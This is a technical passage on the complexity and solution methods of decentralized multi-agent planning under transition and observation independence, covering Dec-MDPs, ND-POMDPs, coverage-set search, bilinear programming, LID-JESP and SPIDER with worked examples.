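A policy that ignores history can be far smaller than one that uses it. Suppose an agent has four local states and two actions, acts for three steps, and sees its local state before each action. If any of the four states can follow any state, there are 4 possible histories at the first step, 16 at the second and 64 at the third. A history-based policy must assign an action to each of these 84 histories, so there are 2⁸⁴ such policies, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵. A policy based on the local state and the time needs only 4 × 3 = 12 entries, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 such policies. For two agents, this reduces the number of joint policies from about 3.7 × 10⁵⁰ to 16,777,216.

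The gap widens quickly with more steps:

| Steps | Entries in a history policy | Entries in a local-state policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84 | 12 |
| 5 | 1,364 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,398,100 | 40 |

A local-state policy for agent i has |Sᵢ| × h entries. If h, the number of steps, is at most polynomial in the size of the input, a computer can write down a joint policy and check it in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. The check computes the probability of each state at each step and adds up the expected rewards. In a general Dec-MDP, the policy can be exponentially large and checking it can take exponential time.

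The number of joint policies still grows exponentially, because each extra entry multiplies it by the number of actions. The planner can check any one policy quickly, but it may have to search through a very large number to find a good one.

### Why a shared reward still makes planning hard

Given one agent's policy, a planner can find the other's best response in polynomial time, but choosing both policies together is hard. Becker and colleagues prove this hardness using the one-step team problem that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had shown to be NP-complete. In that problem, each of two agents sees its own random number and chooses an action, and the cost depends on both numbers and both actions. This can easily be written as an independent Dec-MDP in which each agent moves from a starting state to a random local state that represents its number, and then acts. The agents interact only through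 the reward.

In a map-coloring example, the environment draws a country at random for each agent. Each agent sees only its own country and names one of three colors. The team's reward is -1 if the agents have the same country and name different colors, or if they have neighboring countries and name the same color, and 0 otherwise.

The team can reach an expected reward of 0 only if both agents use the same table of colors and that table gives neighboring countries different colors, which is possible only if three colors are enough for the map. Deciding whether three colors are enough is NP-complete. If agent 2's table were fixed, agent 1 could choose the best color for each country separately, but changing one color may require agent 2 to change several others.

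The example resembles the tiling problem, in which a short number describes an enormous board. But here the input lists every country, so a complete coloring is no longer than the input and a computer can check it quickly.

### When the planner can treat the agents separately

If the team's reward is also a sum of separate local rewards, R = R₁(s₁, a₁) + R₂(s₂, a₂), the problem is called reward independent. The agents then have nothing left to coordinate, so the planner can solve one MDP for each agent and combine the results. This makes the problem P-complete, like a single MDP. Reward independence holds for two rovers that collect unrelated data, but not for two that might photograph the same rock if the second photograph is worth less than the first.

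The published definitions allow the team's reward to be any function that rises with each local reward, not just a sum. When outcomes are random, a choice that raises an agent's expected local reward can then lower the team's expected reward, which can't happen with a sum. Suppose the team's reward is the square root of R₁ + R₂, and R₂ is always 0. Agent 1 can choose a guaranteed reward of 4 or an even chance of 0 or 10. The gamble has the higher expected local reward, 5 instead of 4, but it gives the team an expected reward of only 1.58, compared with 2 for the guaranteed choice.

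Goldman and Zilberstein also study teams with a shared goal. Every action carries a penalty, except that an agent that has reached its part of the goal can wait without one. The team earns an additional reward if all the agents are in place at the deadline. The agents' rewards are not independent, because one agent's arrival is worth nothing if its partner doesn't arrive. Even so, they conclude that the problem is P-complete if there is only one goal and all actions other than waiting carry the same penalty. Each agent follows the route to its own part of the goal with the lowest total penalty.

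The proof assumes that the lowest-cost route is the best one. This is correct if that route also gives the robot its highest chance of arriving on time, as on an open grid where every move succeeds with the same probability. But suppose each robot has three steps to reach its goal, each step costs 1, and the team earns 10 if both robots arrive. A risky route reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise misses the deadline, so its expected cost is 2. A safe route always reaches the goal in three steps, so it costs 3.

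| Routes | Probability that both arrive | Expected cost | Team's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both risky | 0.25 | 4 | −1.5 |
| One risky, one safe | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Both safe | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The routes that use the fewest resources give the worst result. In such problems, how much a robot gains from a safer route depends on how likely its partner is to arrive.

If there are several meeting places, the planner can compute the robots' routes to each one and pick the place with the highest team value. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that this is optimal if costs are uniform and neither robot can ever gain by switching to another goal along the way. The second condition can fail even though the robots never exchange information, because a robot that drifts toward another meeting place may do better by going there if its partner might also end up there.

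### A common shorthand about independence

These results form a ladder, from no independence to full independence:

| Finite-horizon Dec-MDP | Complexity |
|---|---|
| No independence, with or without a goal | NEXP-complete |
| Independent transitions and observations | NP-complete |
| The same, with one goal and uniform costs | P-complete, if the cheapest routes are also the surest |
| Independent transitions, observations and rewards | P-complete |

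The textbook chapter *Collaborative Agents* has a similar table, but its caption is too broad. The caption refers to factored Dec-POMDPs, meaning any Dec-POMDP whose state divides into local parts, but the entries for NP and P hold for Dec-MDPs, in which each agent can see its own local state.

A team of one shows why, since all three independence conditions hold automatically when an agent has no teammates to affect. If that agent can't see its state, its problem is a POMDP, which is PSPACE-complete rather than P-complete as the caption implies. Adding more agents with unrelated hidden states gives several separate POMDPs, which are no easier.

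The chapter's own discussion of ND-POMDPs supports the same conclusion. These have independent transitions and observations, but the chapter notes that their policies depend on histories and that their worst-case complexity is the same as for a general Dec-POMDP. Amato and colleagues state the NP result more carefully, limiting it to Dec-MDPs and requiring that the environment have no hidden part of its own, such as an unseen moving target.

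### The coverage-set algorithm

Becker and colleagues introduced the first algorithm to solve independent Dec-MDPs optimally without trying every joint policy. It relies on the agents having only a few ways to affect each other's rewards. In one example, three rovers explore neighboring regions, and three sites lie on the boundaries between them. Each rover earns a local reward for its data, and the team's reward needs an adjustment c if two rovers collect data at the same site:

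| Site | Value of one rover's data | Value if two rovers collect data | Adjustment c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 15 | +5 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | −9 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | −4 |

At site 2, the two sets of data complement each other. At site 4, the second set is redundant, so the adjustment cancels its local reward. At site 5, the second set is worth half as much as the first.

For two rovers, the team's value is

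V₁(π₁) + V₂(π₂) + Σₖ cₖ · Pₖ(π₁) · Pₖ(π₂)

where Vᵢ(πᵢ) is rover i's expected local reward and Pₖ(πᵢ) is the probability that it completes shared task k. Multiplying the probabilities is correct because the rovers don't affect each other's progress. All that rover 1 needs to know about rover 2's policy is how likely it is to complete each shared task.

Suppose there is one shared task, testing a rock, and the team earns an extra 8 if both rovers do it. Let x be the probability that rover 2 tests the rock. Rover 1 has three useful policies:

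| Rover 1's policy | Local reward | Probability of testing the rock | Value to the team, given x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the rock | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Test the rock if time allows | 9 | 0.5 | 9 + 4x |
| Go straight to the rock | 6 | 1 | 6 + 8x |

The last column leaves out rover 2's local reward, which rover 1 can't change. Each policy's value is a straight line in x. The algorithm looks for every policy that is best for some value of x, a collection called the coverage set:

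1. It solves rover 1's MDP for the two extreme cases. With x = 0, the best policy is to skip the rock, for a value of 10. With x = 1, it is to go straight there, for 14.
2. The lines for these two policies cross at x = 0.5, where both are worth 10. The algorithm solves the MDP at this point and finds a better policy, testing the rock if time allows, which is worth 11.
3. The new line crosses the others at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75. Solving the MDP there gives no better policy, so the coverage set is complete.
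4. For each policy in the set, the algorithm finds rover 2's best response and returns the best pair.

The algorithm can stop once it finds no better policy at the crossing points. The highest of several straight lines is a convex function, so between any two of its points it never rises above the straight line joining them. If the same known policy is optimal at both ends of an interval, no other policy can be better in between.

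Suppose rover 2 has the same options, except that going straight to the rock earns it a local reward of 7. The best totals are 20 if rover 1 skips the rock, 20 if it tests the rock when time allows, and 21 if it goes straight there. The algorithm therefore sends both rovers to the rock. A planner that improved one rover at a time could start with both skipping the rock and stop at 20, because neither can gain by going alone.

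With several shared tasks, x becomes a list of probabilities and the lines become planes. The number of crossing points can then grow very quickly, and the algorithm must solve another MDP for each one.

### Bilinear programming

Petrik and Zilberstein (2009, reposted 2014), in *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning*, found a faster way to search the same space. They describe each agent's policy by the probability that the agent visits each local state and takes each action there. If x and y are the lists of these probabilities for agents 1 and 2, the problem is to maximize

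r₁ᵀx + xᵀRy + r₂ᵀy

Here r₁ and r₂ contain the local rewards, and R contains the joint reward for each pair of entries. Linear constraints ensure that the probability of leaving a local state equals the probability of entering it. Each agent has its own constraints, because neither affects how the other's local state changes.

The problem is bilinear, so it becomes linear if either x or y is fixed. Solving for x and y alternately is essentially the JESP method, which can stop at a poor joint policy. Petrik and Zilberstein instead track how far the result might be from the optimum.

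In the rock example, the planner solves rover 1's MDP at x = 0 and x = 1 and gets best values of 10 and 14. By convexity, the best value at x = 0.5 is at most 12, the midpoint. The policies found so far are worth 10 there, so the possible error is 2, which is larger than anywhere else. The planner then solves the MDP at x = 0.5 and gets 11, which reduces the possible error to at most 0.5 for any x. The coverage-set algorithm examines the same point but doesn't compute an upper bound, so it can't bound its error until it finishes.

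Petrik and Zilberstein also reduce the number of dimensions. In their tests, two rovers had six sites to visit and 15 units of time, and could run an experiment or skip it at each site. This gives 6 × 15 × 2 = 180 entries in y. But the joint reward depends only on whether each rover ran an experiment at a shared site, not when. With five shared sites, the planner can replace the 180 entries with five probabilities. It finds this reduction automatically from the matrix R, and can also drop interactions that have little effect, with a bound on the resulting error.

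The new method solved all 200 test problems with four shared sites in under a second on average. In a very similar test with up to four shared sites, the coverage-set algorithm had solved 76% of the problems, and the slowest of those took about four hours. Petrik and Zilberstein estimate that their method is about 10,000 times as fast. It usually found the optimal policy within the first few rounds and spent most of its time proving that no better policy existed.

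Its guaranteed running time is still exponential in the number of dimensions. But if the number of ways the agents can interact is fixed, the work needed for a given accuracy grows only linearly with the size of the agents' local problems. The method works best for two agents. It can handle more if each joint reward involves only two agents and the team splits into two groups with no joint rewards inside either group. A row of rovers that each interact only with their immediate neighbors meets these conditions.

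General two-agent Dec-POMDPs can take the same bilinear form, but the program is exponentially larger than the original problem. This exponential growth is consistent with Dec-POMDPs being NEXP-complete, since solving a bilinear program is NP-complete.

### Heuristic search over local-state policies

Compressing the reward helps less when agents can interact at many places and times. For example, robots that earn a reward whenever they are on the same square have a new set of possible interactions at every step. Dibangoye and colleagues developed the Markov policy search algorithm for such problems.

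The algorithm keeps a probability for each joint state. At each step, it chooses a decision rule that assigns an action to each local state of each agent. The rule and the current probabilities determine the next probabilities. This is a simpler form of the occupancy-state method for general Dec-POMDPs, which must also track the agents' histories.

Markov policy search starts with optimistic value estimates from the MMDP. It follows the most promising rules from the first step to the last, computes the value of the resulting policy, and lowers the estimates that were too high. It repeats this until the best policy found is within a chosen error of the upper bound.

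Choosing even one rule can be difficult. On an 8 × 8 grid, each robot has 64 squares and five actions, so the team has 5¹²⁸ possible rules for a single step, or about 2.9 × 10⁸⁹. An early version of the algorithm listed every rule and ran out of memory on all the large problems. A second version treats the choice as a constraint optimization problem, with one variable for each robot and square, so it can rule out many combinations without listing them.

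The second version solved these two-agent problems on a dual-core Mac with 2 GB of memory:

| Benchmark | Joint states | Steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling Robots | 4 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Meeting on a 3 × 3 grid | 81 | 1,000 | 34 |
| Meeting on an 8 × 8 grid | 4,096 | 100 | 215 |
| Navigation (MIT) | 7,225 | 100 | 1,236 |
| Navigation (ISR) | 8,100 | 100 | 1,294 |
| Navigation (Pentagon) | 9,801 | 50 | 1,034 |

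For five steps on the 3 × 3 grid, Markov policy search took 0.13 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for a general Dec-POMDP search and 571 seconds for bilinear programming. The tests ran on different machines, and the bilinear solver was generic. Dibangoye and colleagues expected a specialized solver to change the bilinear times by no more than a factor of ten, which would still leave bilinear programming much slower on this problem.

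The 3 × 3 grid is also one of Koops's 2024 benchmarks, called Grid3x3. Markov policy search and Koops's general programs both give a value of 1.49 for six steps, but Koops's programs reached at most seven steps. Markov policy search had handled 1,000 steps 12 years earlier because it could use the robots' independence.

Planning is harder for larger teams. Dibangoye and colleagues tested groups of recycling robots whose joint rewards could depend on the whole team. Planning ten steps took about 5,000 seconds for six robots and, on a more powerful machine, about 40,000 seconds for ten. Each robot has only two local states and three actions, but ten of them have 1,024 joint states and 59,049 joint actions, so a full reward table has about 60 million entries. Adding more interactions between the robots increased the running time much less than adding more robots. The coverage-set and bilinear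 methods, by contrast, depend on interactions being rare.

Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues continued this work in *Producing Efficient Error-bounded Solutions for Transition Independent Decentralized MDPs*, with algorithms that also limit how far the result can be from optimal.

### Recent variations

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) studies teams whose rewards have diminishing returns, as when a second photograph of a rock adds less reward than the first. Each agent's local state changes independently of the others', but the policies map the joint state to a joint action. The agents therefore need to know one another's local states when they act, which makes the problem closer to an MMDP than to a Dec-MDP.

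Another approach lets agents interact only when they are in the same group. In *Thinking Beyond Visibility* (2025), agents move through a common space and the groups change with their positions. In the basic model, the agents' transitions are independent, but their rewards depend on the other agents in their group. A more general version also lets an agent's movements depend on the states and actions of its group, so robots in the same group can block or push one another.

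## What if agents affect each other only through rewards shared with neighbours?

An agent in an independent Dec-MDP always knows its own local state, and only its teammates' local states are hidden from it. This model doesn't fit a network of sensors tracking a vehicle. The sensors can't interfere with one another, but they can all be wrong about where the vehicle is, and even their combined observations may not reveal its position.

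*Networked Distributed POMDPs* (Nair, Varakantham and colleagues, 2005) introduced the ND-POMDP for such teams. It keeps transition and observation independence but drops joint full observability. It also requires the team's reward to be a sum of terms, each involving a usually small group of agents.

### A part of the world that no agent can change

The state of an ND-POMDP has a local part sᵢ for each agent and an unaffectable part s₀, such as the position of a target or the weather. The transition and observation functions are

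T(s′ | s, a) = T₀(s₀′ | s₀) · ∏ᵢ Tᵢ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, s₀, aᵢ)

O(o | a, s′) = ∏ᵢ Oᵢ(oᵢ | aᵢ, sᵢ′, s₀′)

No action appears in T₀, so the agents can't influence s₀, but s₀ can influence them. For example, wind can push a drone off course, and a drone's camera can detect a vehicle. Dec-Tiger isn't an ND-POMDP, because an agent that opens a door moves the tiger.

In the smallest test problem from Nair and colleagues, three sensors stand in a row. Each can scan east, scan west or turn off. Target 1 is either absent or between sensors 1 and 2, and target 2 is either absent or between sensors 2 and 3, so s₀ has four possible values. The sensors never move, so they have no local states. A sensor that scans a target's location detects the target with probability 0.8, and a sensor that scans an empty location reports a target with probability 0.1.

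As in Dec-Tiger, the sensors' errors are independent, but their reports are correlated. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 both scan a location where target 1 is present with probability 0.5. Each sensor reports a target with probability 0.45. If sensor 1 reports one, the probability that sensor 2 also does rises to 0.72.

### A reward for each group

A sensor can't track a target alone. The team earns 90 if sensors 1 and 2 scan target 1 at the same time, and 70 if sensors 2 and 3 scan target 2 at the same time. The team loses 5 for each sensor that scans an empty location.

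Sensor 2 has to choose between the targets. If target 1 is present with probability 0.5 and target 2 with probability 0.4, the expected reward from a joint scan is 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 10 = 40 for sensors 1 and 2, and 0.4 × 70 − 0.6 × 10 = 22 for sensors 2 and 3. For a single step, sensors 1 and 2 should therefore scan target 1's location while sensor 3 stays off. In later steps, sensor 2's observations may give it reason to turn the other way, but sensors 1 and 3 can't see those observations and must predict which way it will face.

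In general, the reward is R(s, a) = Σₗ Rₗ, where each term Rₗ depends on s₀ and on the local states and actions of one group of agents. An interaction hypergraph shows these groups, with a node for each agent and a hyperedge for each reward term. A hyperedge can connect any number of agents, whereas an edge in an ordinary graph connects two.

*Collaborative Agents* gives an example with five agents:

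R = R₁₂₃ + R₃₄ + R₅

Agents 1, 2 and 3 share one reward term, agents 3 and 4 share another, and agent 5 has a term of its own. Two agents are neighbors if they appear in the same term, so agent 3 has three neighbors and agent 5 has none.

### Locality of interaction

The value of a joint policy splits in the same way as the reward. To compute the expected value of R₃₄ at some step, the planner needs the probability of each combination of s₀, s₃, s₄, a₃ and a₄. It can find this by starting with the whole team's probabilities and summing over everything that agents 1, 2 and 5 might do or observe. For any given path of s₀, these agents' probabilities are separate factors that add up to one, so they drop out. Only the policies of agents 3 and 4 remain. The same is true at every step, and therefore

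V(π) = V₁₂₃(π₁, π₂, π₃) + V₃₄(π₃, π₄) + V₅(π₅)

Nair and colleagues prove the general result by working backwards from the last step. Its main consequence, which they call locality of interaction, is that when an agent changes its policy, only the terms that include that agent can change.

| Agent that changes its policy | Terms that can change | Policies the agent must know to find its best response |
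|---|---|---|
| 1 | V₁₂₃ | π₂ and π₃ |
| 2 | V₁₂₃ | π₁ and π₃ |
| 3 | V₁₂₃ and V₃₄ | π₁, π₂ and π₄ |
| 4 | V₃₄ | π₃ |
| 5 | V₅ | None |

This would fail if agent 1 could block agent 4's path, because π₁ would then affect V₃₄ even though agents 1 and 4 share no reward.

In a factored MMDP, the value function may not split into small terms even when the reward does, for instance when faults spread through a row of computers. In an ND-POMDP, the value of a fixed joint policy does split, because agents can't affect one another's states and each policy uses only its own agent's observations. The planner still has to coordinate its choice of policies, because π₃ appears in two terms.

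The split can greatly reduce the planner's work. With three actions, two observations and two steps, each agent has 27 policy trees, so five agents have 27⁵ = 14,348,907 joint policies. Instead of evaluating them all, the planner can take each of agent 3's trees in turn and find the best pair of trees for agents 1 and 2 and, separately, the best tree for agent 4. It can choose agent 5's tree on its own. This requires 27³ + 27² + 27 = 20,439 evaluations of individual terms.

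A third step raises the number of trees per agent to 2,187 and the number of evaluations to about 10 billion. The network structure slows the growth in evaluations as agents are added, but the number of trees per agent is still doubly exponential in the horizon.

### Best responses from neighbors

JESP, the method that improves one agent's policy at a time, normally has to consider the whole team in every best response. Nair and colleagues adapted it to networks under the name LID-JESP, for "locally interacting distributed joint equilibrium search for policies". The agents plan together before they act:

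1. Each agent picks a random policy and sends it to its neighbors.
2. Each agent computes its best response to its neighbors' policies, and how much the team would gain if it alone switched.
3. Neighbors compare their possible gains. An agent switches only if its gain is the largest in its neighborhood, with ties going to the agent with the lowest number.
4. Agents that switched send their new policies to their neighbors, and the process repeats.

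The third step prevents neighbors from switching at the same time, because doing so could leave the team worse off. Agents that aren't neighbors can safely switch together. In the five-agent example, agent 1 can improve V₁₂₃ while agent 4 improves V₃₄, and the team receives both gains.

An agent can tell when to stop without seeing the whole network. It counts the rounds since it last had a possible gain, and in every round, if any neighbor has a smaller count, it adopts the smallest one. Information about a possible gain spreads by one link per round. An agent stops when its count equals the network's diameter, which is the most links on the shortest path between any two agents. Nair and colleagues prove that by then no agent can improve the team's value on its own.

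Finding an agent's best response still means solving a POMDP whose hidden state includes the neighbors' observation histories. In a chain of four sensors with six steps, each sensor has 32 possible observation histories before the last action. A sensor in the middle must track 32² = 1,024 combinations of its two neighbors' histories, compared with 32,768 if it tracked all three teammates.

Nair and colleagues tested chains of three and four sensors for up to six steps, and a P-shaped network of five sensors for up to five. On the longer horizons, LID-JESP was about ten times as fast as both ordinary JESP and a version of LID-JESP that treated all agents as neighbors. The table gives averages over five random starts with a horizon of two:

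| Network | Method | Rounds | Best responses computed | Agents switching per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of four | LID-JESP | 3.4 | 13.6 | 1.41 |
| Chain of four | LID-JESP, all agents as neighbors | 4.8 | 19.2 | 1.00 |
| Chain of four | JESP | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0.44 |
| P-shape of five | LID-JESP | 4.2 | 21.0 | 1.19 |
| P-shape of five | LID-JESP, all agents as neighbors | 5.8 | 29.0 | 1.00 |
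| P-shape of five | JESP | 10.6 | 10.6 | 0.47 |

LID-JESP computed more best responses than JESP, but each took less computation. The experiment ran on one machine, so it didn't measure the additional time that could be saved by having every agent compute its own best response in parallel.

Like JESP, the method can stop at a poor joint policy. Nair and colleagues compared the results of five random starts with the optimum for three steps and concluded that the method is worth running several times, keeping the best result.

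### Searching for the best joint policy

Nair and colleagues used a second method, the global optimal algorithm (GOA), to find the optimum. It arranges the agents in a tree and finds the best policies for the lower agents given each policy of the agent above them. In the chain of three sensors, it puts sensor 2 at the top. Once sensor 2's policy is fixed, sensors 1 and 3 have no effect on each other, so the algorithm can search their policies separately. For three steps, it evaluates 2 × 2,187² pairs of policies, about 9.6 million, instead of about 10 billion joint policies.

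Some networks contain loops. In a five-agent network drawn by Amato and colleagues, agents 2, 3, 5 and 4 form a ring, and agent 1 is attached to agent 2. GOA can handle this network by fixing agent 2's policy, which breaks the ring, and solving the rest as a tree. But it has to repeat this for every policy agent 2 could follow.

*Letting loose a SPIDER on a network of POMDPs* (Varakantham, Marecki and colleagues, 2007) introduced SPIDER, a faster search that can rule out many policies without evaluating them fully. It starts with the agent at the top of the tree and computes an upper bound on the value of each of that agent's policies by assuming that the agents below can see the full state. It then explores the policies with the highest bounds first. In the paper's example, the first complete joint policy has a value of 234. The next policy for the top agent has an upper bound of 232, so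 SPIDER can discard it along with every joint policy that includes it.

A version called SPIDER-ABS also computes bounds for incomplete policies. For example, if a sensor's first action is "scan east" and the bound is too low, the planner can discard every longer policy that begins with that action.

Two further versions trade some of the reward for speed:

- VAX discards a policy if its upper bound is less than ε above the best value found. With ε = 5, it would discard a policy with a bound of 238 in the example above, because 238 is less than 234 + 5. The final loss is at most ε times the number of agents at the bottom of the tree.
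- PAX guarantees a chosen percentage of the optimal value. At 98%, it would also discard the policy with a bound of 238, because 98% of 238 is about 233.

Varakantham and colleagues stopped each run after 10,000 seconds. With a horizon of three, the optimal methods compared as follows:

| Network | GOA | SPIDER-ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of three | Finished | 230 times as fast as GOA |
| Chain of four | Finished | 58 times as fast as GOA |
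| Star of four | Out of time | Finished |
| Star of five | Out of time | Finished |
| P-shape of five | Out of time | Out of time |

On the five-agent star network, VAX was 15 times as fast as SPIDER-ABS, and PAX was eight times as fast. VAX and PAX both came within 20% of the optimum on every network, though for the P-shaped network the comparison was with an upper bound on the optimum.

The actual results were much better than the guarantees. On the chain of three with four steps, lowering PAX's guarantee from 70% to 30% made the planner 170 times as fast, yet the policy it found was just as good. The planner had found a good policy early and spent most of its time ruling out alternatives.

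### Larger networks

These experiments covered no more than five agents and six steps. Marecki, Gupta and colleagues noted in *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2008) that applications such as mobile sensor networks could involve hundreds of agents, while published methods had handled at most five. They represented policies as finite-state controllers and gave some agents more memory than others, which let them plan for teams of ten or more.

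In 2009, Akshat Kumar and Shlomo Zilberstein introduced constraint-based dynamic programming, which reduces the growth with both the horizon and the number of agents. Like the earlier memory-bounded methods, it builds policy trees from the last step backward and keeps only a fixed number for each agent. At each step, it does the following:

1. It builds each agent's new trees from the ones it kept.
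2. It picks a probability distribution over states that the team is likely to face at that point.
3. For each reward term, it computes the value of every combination of the group's trees under this distribution.
4. It finds the best combination for the whole team by eliminating one agent at a time, and keeps those trees.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for other distributions until it has enough trees.

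The elimination step works as it does in a factored MMDP, except that the planner chooses policy trees instead of single actions. Suppose five sensors stand in a row and each keeps three trees. With three actions and two observations, each sensor then has 3 × 3² = 27 new trees, and the team has more than 14 million combinations. The planner needs only four tables, one for each pair of neighbours, with 27² = 729 entries each.

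If the number of trees and the width of the graph stay fixed, computation grows linearly with the number of agents and the number of steps. Kumar and Zilberstein reported that the method ran orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods and found better policies on all their test problems. But it can discard a tree that the optimal joint policy needs, so it doesn't guarantee an optimal result.

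In 2014, Dibangoye and colleagues used locality of interaction to extend their occupancy-state method to larger networks while preserving its guarantee of optimality.

The unaffectable state can also limit planning by taking too many values. In the sensor problems it includes the positions of all the targets, so ten targets with three possible positions each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 values. A planner can avoid some of this growth if the targets move independently and each reward term depends on only a few of them.

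All these planners need an accurate model. *Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Networked Distributed POMDPs* (2011) presents a method that learns without one and uses the network to divide the learning among the agents. Its policies earned much more reward than nearly optimal policies for agents that don't communicate. But its agents communicated while learning and acting, so part of the advantage may come from the extra information.

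### Hidden local states without a shared hidden state

Amato and colleagues list ND-POMDPs as NEXP-complete, the same class as general Dec-POMDPs, but don't give a proof. Allen (2009), in *Agent Interactions in Decentralized Environments*, proves NEXP-completeness for several restricted kinds of Dec-MDP, including those in which only the rewards are independent and those in which agents affect only which actions are available to each other, such as two people who share a rowboat. None of these results covers ND-POMDPs, whose agents can't influence one another's states or available actions.

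A simpler case helps show where the difficulty comes from. In this case, the agents have independent transitions and observations and can't see their own local states, but there is no unaffectable state. Goldman and Zilberstein left its complexity open in 2004. An argument from the definitions gives an answer, though it is not a published theorem.

Assume that the agents' starting states are independent and that the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the input. Let xᵢᵗ(sᵢ, aᵢ) be the probability that agent i is in local state sᵢ and takes action aᵢ at step t. Since nothing links the agents' histories, the team's value is

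V(π) = Σₜ Σₛ,ₐ R(s, a) · ∏ᵢ xᵢᵗ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The value therefore depends on each agent's policy only through these probabilities. A 30-step policy tree with two possible observations at each step has more than a billion nodes, but for an agent with four local states and three actions, it produces only 30 × 4 × 3 = 360 probabilities.

A computer can guess such a tree and compute its probabilities without ever storing the whole tree:

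1. It starts at the root with the probability of each local state, guesses an action, and adds these probabilities to the running totals for that step and action.
2. It follows one observation to the next node. There it computes the probability of having received that observation and being in each local state, guesses another action, and updates the totals again.
3. At the end of a branch, it goes back to the last node with an unexplored observation and continues from there. It erases its work on the finished branch.
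4. When it has covered the whole tree, it keeps only the totals and moves on to the next agent.
5. After the last agent, it computes the team's value from the totals and checks whether it is at least K.

At any moment, the computer stores only the totals and one branch of one tree, which takes polynomial memory. The numbers also fit in polynomial memory, because each probability is a sum of products with at most polynomially many factors. Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that guessing doesn't enlarge the class of problems solvable in polynomial memory, so the planning problem is in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard, because with one agent it is an ordinary POMDP.

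Independent Dec-POMDPs of this kind are therefore PSPACE-complete. They are harder than independent Dec-MDPs unless NP = PSPACE, and easier than general Dec-POMDPs unless PSPACE = NEXP.

### How a shared hidden state restores the difficulty

The argument fails if the agents' observations depend on the same changing, hidden state, because the probability of their joint observations can't then be found by multiplying their separate probabilities. For example, two Dec-Tiger agents that each listen once hear the tiger on the same side with probability 0.745, but multiplying would give 0.5.

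If the tiger never moves, the planner can fix the calculation by keeping separate totals for each side. Given the tiger's position, the agents' errors are independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the correct result. The same approach works for starting states that are correlated across agents, and the number of totals remains polynomial in both cases.

If the tiger instead moves at random between steps, the planner needs separate totals for every path the tiger might take. Over 30 steps, there are more than a billion paths.

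The tiling puzzle shows that no method is likely to avoid this growth. The simpler of its two translations is already an ND-POMDP with two agents, no local states and a single reward term. The unaffectable state s₀ generates the digits and records how the squares are related. Each agent observes only the digits of its own square, which depend only on s₀, and no action has any effect until the agents name their tiles. The reward R₁₂(s₀, a₁, a₂) then depends on whether the answers pass the tests.

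The agents have to repeat their digits in the translation for Dec-MDPs, but not in the one for ND-POMDPs, because an ND-POMDP's joint observations don't have to reveal the state. ND-POMDPs are therefore NEXP-hard, and they are NEXP-complete under the usual limit on the horizon because they are a special case of Dec-POMDPs. This derivation supports the entry in Amato and colleagues' list. A sparser network doesn't reduce the worst-case complexity, since two agents with one shared reward term are enough to make the problem NEXP-hard.

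The result depends on whether s₀ can affect each agent's local state and observations, and published definitions differ on this. Nair and colleagues let it affect both, but in the formulas in *Collaborative Agents* it can affect only the reward. Under those formulas, the planner could replace each reward with its average over the possible values of s₀ at that step, and the PSPACE argument would apply again. The formulas also can't describe target tracking, because a sensor's observations would not depend on where the target is.

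| Team with independent transitions and observations | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Each agent sees its local state, and there is no unaffectable state | NP-complete |
| Local states are hidden, and there is no unaffectable state | PSPACE-complete, by the argument above |
| A hidden unaffectable state affects observations but never changes | PSPACE-complete, by the same argument |
| A hidden unaffectable state affects observations and changes at random | NEXP-complete |

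## Do real teams meet these assumptions, and what happens when they do not?

A network of fixed sensors, like the one in the earlier target-tracking example, comes close to being an ND-POMDP. But if a target vehicle notices a scan and drives away, the sensors' actions have changed its position, so its position is no longer an unaffectable state. Sonar devices can also drown out each other's echoes, which violates observation independence. In either case, the problem becomes a general Dec-POMDP.

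In another example, two warehouse robots each know their own square but can block each other in a corridor. If the state consists only of the two positions, this is a Dec-MDP with local full observability. But the robots' transitions aren't independent, because whether robot 1 moves forward depends on where robot 2 is. The NP-completeness result for independent agents therefore doesn't apply. If a ceiling camera sends both positions to both robots at every step, the problem becomes an MMDP.

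Two robots carrying a table affect each other at every step. But a robot that grips one end firmly can work out where the other end is, so each may know everything that matters. If so, the problem is a small MMDP. If the robot in front sees obstacles that its partner can't, the problem is a Dec-POMDP, and a tug on the table can serve as a message, like the mark on the blackboard in the parcel example.

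A team with unreliable radios doesn't meet the MPOMDP's requirement that every message arrive before the next action. Its problem is a Dec-POMDP in which each agent's observation includes any messages it received. Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan note in *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* (2011) that limited bandwidth and synchronization problems often make communication-based solutions brittle.

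| Team | What holds | What fails | Remaining model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sensors, target that doesn't react | Independent transitions and observations, local rewards | Joint full observability | ND-POMDP |
| Robots that can block each other | Each knows its own position | Transition independence | General Dec-MDP |
| Two robots carrying one object | Full observability, if neither sees anything the other can't infer | Transition independence | MMDP, otherwise Dec-POMDP |
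| Team with unreliable radios | Agents share some observations | Instant and certain delivery | Dec-POMDP |

Lost messages do limited harm if the agents plan for them. Suppose the Dec-Tiger agents have two steps. They both listen first, then report to each other what they heard. In the second step, each opens a door only if it has received a report that matches what it heard, and otherwise listens again. The plan's expected total reward is 10.8 if every message arrives, 9.0 if each is lost with probability 0.1, and 2.6 if each is lost with probability 0.5.

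Plans that give silence a meaning are riskier. In an earlier example, an agent started an exchange only if it heard the tiger on the left, so silence meant "right". Suppose agent 1 hears the tiger on the left and agent 2 hears it on the right, but agent 1's message is lost. Agent 2 concludes that both heard it on the right and opens the left door, while agent 1 gets no reply and listens. The tiger is equally likely to be on either side, so the expected reward for that step is −46, compared with −2 if the message had arrived.

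### Near-independence can be as hard as no independence

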